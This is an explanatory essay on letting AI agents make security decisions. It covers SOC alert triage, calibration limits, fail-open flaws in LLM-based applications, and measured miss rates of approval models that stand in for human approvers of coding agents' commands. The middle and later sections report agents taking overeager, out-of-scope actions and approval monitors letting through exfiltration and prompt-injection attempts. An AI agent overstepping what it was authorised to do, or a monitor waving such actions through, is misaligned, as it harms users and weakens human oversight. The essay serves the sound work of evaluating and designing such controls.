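Suppose a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $100,000. Dismissing an alert without review is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is below 1 in 10,000.

Jev cannot report a probability that small. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that all its probabilities were multiples of 0.01 and inferred that it rounds them, so a zero stands for anything below 0.005. An alert reported at zero could therefore be up to 50 times too risky to dismiss. When the researchers repeated identical requests, each option's probability also moved by 0.012 on average. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* found the same two-decimal steps when Jev extracted facts from police reports of car crashes. Some of those facts were too rare for the steps to represent, which left a calibration error that better ranking could not remove.

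A model with finer probabilities would still need testing. By the rule of three, a team would have to check about 30,000 dismissed alerts without finding an attack to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are attacks. At 20 minutes each, that would take one analyst about five years, and by then both the agent and the attacks would have changed. Even then, the team would know only the average risk, and some kinds of alert could be much riskier.

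Even a much looser limit of 5% is hard to meet. At that limit, the Learn Then Test method found an acceptable threshold for only 10 of Messoudi and Mansar's 47 combinations of model and dataset. For the other 37, the software would have to treat every input with caution.

A busy SOC can't review every alert with p above 1 in 10,000. If it has 3,000 alerts a day and time to review 300, reviewing one alert means leaving another unopened. The team should then open the alerts with the highest expected loss (p × M). An agent can help if it ranks alerts well, even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

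### Limiting the harm from a wrong verdict

The simplest way to reduce F is to choose an action that someone can undo. An agent can quarantine an email instead of deleting it, or end a login session instead of closing the account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent Claude Code edits files inside a project without a separate check because the developer can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. A mistaken dismissal is harder to undo because the attack continues in the meantime. A SOC can reduce the damage by keeping the evidence and automatically reopening a closed alert if a related one arrives.

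A system also needs a safe default for when the model gives no answer. It can fail open, letting the action proceed, or fail closed, blocking it. For triage, failing closed means sending the alert to a person. For a mail filter, it could mean holding all of the company's email during an outage, so a simpler backup filter would be better.

Failing closed can also hide a badly working model. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 80 requests the user was allowed to make and 80 that were forbidden. In one run, where the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to write a structured review, the system carried out none of the forbidden requests but only 10 of the permitted ones. It blocked 58 of the forbidden requests only because the model's answer was unusable. When software forced the answers into a valid format, the system carried out 71 permitted requests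 and still no forbidden ones.

Adding a second reviewer can also block many permitted requests. On 1,215 other requests, a larger Qwen model wrongly approved one. Jing and colleagues then required a second model to agree, which removed that error but blocked 171 additional permitted requests. The second reviewer was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That might be true of exporting a customer database, but probably not of a small refund.

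An agent should need more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it when missing a threat is far worse than reviewing an alert, as it was for AIDA's Judge. A fixed rule can add protection, for example by always escalating alerts from the server that stores passwords. The model could raise the priority of such an alert but never close it.

Dos Santos uses the same one-way design. His decision model can lower confidence in a finding or send it for review, but it can't restore one that a fixed check has rejected. The model can also drop some of the planned tests, so a real flaw could go unnoticed. A model failure can therefore be worse than not using the model, although Dos Santos argues that it can't. A one-way design prevents errors in only one direction, so a team has to choose the direction in which errors do more harm.

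### Flaws in 523 applications

The cost rule assumes that the surrounding software carries out the right decision, but Li and colleagues found many cases where it didn't. They searched security advisories and public bug reports for the 523 applications built on decision models and identified 1,359 vulnerabilities of 17 types.

In 78 of these, the application failed open. One program was supposed to ask the user before an agent deleted files. When the model's provider rejected the program's request, the program displayed a warning but still approved the deletion.

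Another 172 involved incomplete policy enforcement, in which some actions could proceed without the checks that the application's own policy required. Li and colleagues rated 44 of these as having a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Without consulting the model, one application approved any command that began with the name of a harmless file-listing program. It did not check for the symbol that writes a command's output to a file, so an approved command could overwrite the keys that control remote logins. Fixed rules can therefore be unsafe, especially when they permit actions rather than forbid them.

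In some applications, the model's verdict replaced a human approval that policy required. This is a mistake even if the verdict is correct. A model can correctly judge that a payment isn't fraudulent even when the person requesting it doesn't have permission to make it.

A correct verdict can also lead to the wrong action. In a home-automation program, the model chose the right option for a request to lock the front door, but the program's code then unlocked the door.

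Li and colleagues judged that 468 of the vulnerabilities, or 34.4%, had no effective fix. Some developers knew this. One program checked a script before approving it, but another process could replace the script before it ran. The developer declined to require manual approval because it would have stopped automated work. Under the cost rule, that choice could be reasonable, but only for someone who had estimated the harm a malicious script could do.

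These figures show that a team should test the whole system, including what happens when the model is unavailable, before it lets verdicts take effect. They don't measure how common such flaws are in commercial security products, because the projects were mostly young and the researchers counted only reported flaws.

### How often do approval models make mistakes?

The best published evidence on how often models wrongly approve or block actions comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the developer's computer. Several products now let a second model approve the riskier commands in place of the developer.

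Anthropic tested Claude Code's approval model on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

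The model first makes a quick judgment and reasons only about the actions it flags. The reasoning reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but increased misses from 6.6% to 17%.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. The miss rates in the table come from synthetic cases, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a system can't guarantee security. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits on files and network access stay in place, so the reviewer replaces only the human approver.

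Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the approval model blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But real users approve 97% of requests, and the testers' block rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

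| Product | Test | Share of bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
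| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Independent researchers got much worse results on ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on tasks such as deleting old files. The approval models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure comes from only 24 actions, of which the model approved 10, 13 and 16 in three rounds of testing.

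The benchmark was deliberately difficult. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not reliably do better. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the models blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

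In one run with the added sentence, Codex's reviewer still wrongly approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. In 15 of those cases, its rationale mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in effect. Reversibility makes a mistake less harmful, but an agent still needs permission to delete a colleague's files.

The cost rule helps decide when a person should approve commands instead. Suppose one command in 1,000 is overeager and the model misses 17% of these. About 1.7 in every 10,000 approved commands are then harmful. If each harmful command costs $100,000, the expected loss is $17 per approved command, so a careful $10 review that caught them all would be worthwhile. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% would save about $2.30 per command. People should therefore carefully review the few commands that could do the most damage rather than click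 through hundreds of routine requests. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Four cases

The grades below apply Kahneman and Klein's three conditions to common security judgments. They are starting points, and a team's own audit results should replace them.

| Case | Regularity | Feedback | Practice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Good | Fair | Good | Act, and audit the emails let through |
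| Known patterns of account misuse | Fair | Good if the team asks employees | Good | Act with reversible steps, and audit dismissals |
| Approval of a coding agent's commands | Fair | Poor | Fair | Let the model approve routine commands and audit it; a person approves irreversible ones |
| Suspected insider or novel intrusion | Poor | Poor | Poor | A person decides |

An agent can quarantine **mass phishing** emails without review. Phishing is common enough to provide many examples, and the team can check where a link leads. Attackers also send similar messages to many people, so one careful employee's report can reveal copies the agent missed. Feedback is still only moderately reliable, because a convincing message may go unreported. The team needs blind audits of the emails the agent lets through, since analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial often accepted wrong "harmless" labels.

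The grade would fall if attackers used AI to write a different message for each recipient, because a report of one message would no longer help identify the others. The grade doesn't apply to a single email that asks an accounts clerk to change a supplier's bank details. Such an email may contain no link to check, and a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, so the clerk should phone the supplier on a number she already has.

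**Known patterns of account misuse.** One known pattern of misuse is a long series of failed passwords followed by a successful login and a new rule that forwards all email to an outside address. The agent can end the session and require a new sign-in, because if the activity turns out to be the employee's own, they only have to sign in again. A person should decide whether to suspend an account that the company needs for its payroll that day.

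The grade for feedback would fall to poor if the team stopped asking employees about dismissed logins. Regularity would fall for a while if the company introduced remote-access software that made ordinary logins appear to come from abroad. Good results on varied seeded attacks would justify letting the agent take stronger action.

The effect of a coding agent's command is often clear, but whether the user has authorised it is not. Feedback on approvals is poor because real failures are rare and people may not notice them. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on, although its model had processed far more ordinary commands. Routine commands can still run without human review inside a sandbox with fixed limits, where most mistakes do little damage. A person should approve commands that delete shared data, change live systems or send private files elsewhere.

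A written statement of what the agent may change would improve the grade most. The approval model also needs information about what each command will affect. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier commands reduced them to 2%. The scope statements came from the benchmark's answers, so a busy developer's instructions would probably help less. Giving the agent passwords for live systems would lower the grade, because its mistakes would do more damage.

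An agent has few similar cases to learn from when it judges a suspected insider or a novel intrusion. An employee who copies 4,000 files before resigning may be stealing them or handing over her work, and the security team may never find out which. An innocent employee could lose her job over a wrong accusation. The agent may also be confidently wrong about a novel intrusion.

A person's intuition isn't reliable here either, since she has had no better feedback than the agent. She should still make the decision, because she can seek new evidence, for example by asking the employee's manager whether he requested the files, and because someone has to answer for the result. For an accusation, a second person should examine the evidence before hearing the first person's opinion.

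The agent can still take precautions that cause little disruption. An estimate of 2% to 50% for the probability that a laptop is under attack is too vague for most purposes, but the whole range is above the 0.5% threshold for isolating the laptop. The grade can also improve during an investigation. Once investigators identify the intruder's tool, they can give the agent a specific pattern to look for, and it can isolate other laptops that show the pattern without waiting for approval.
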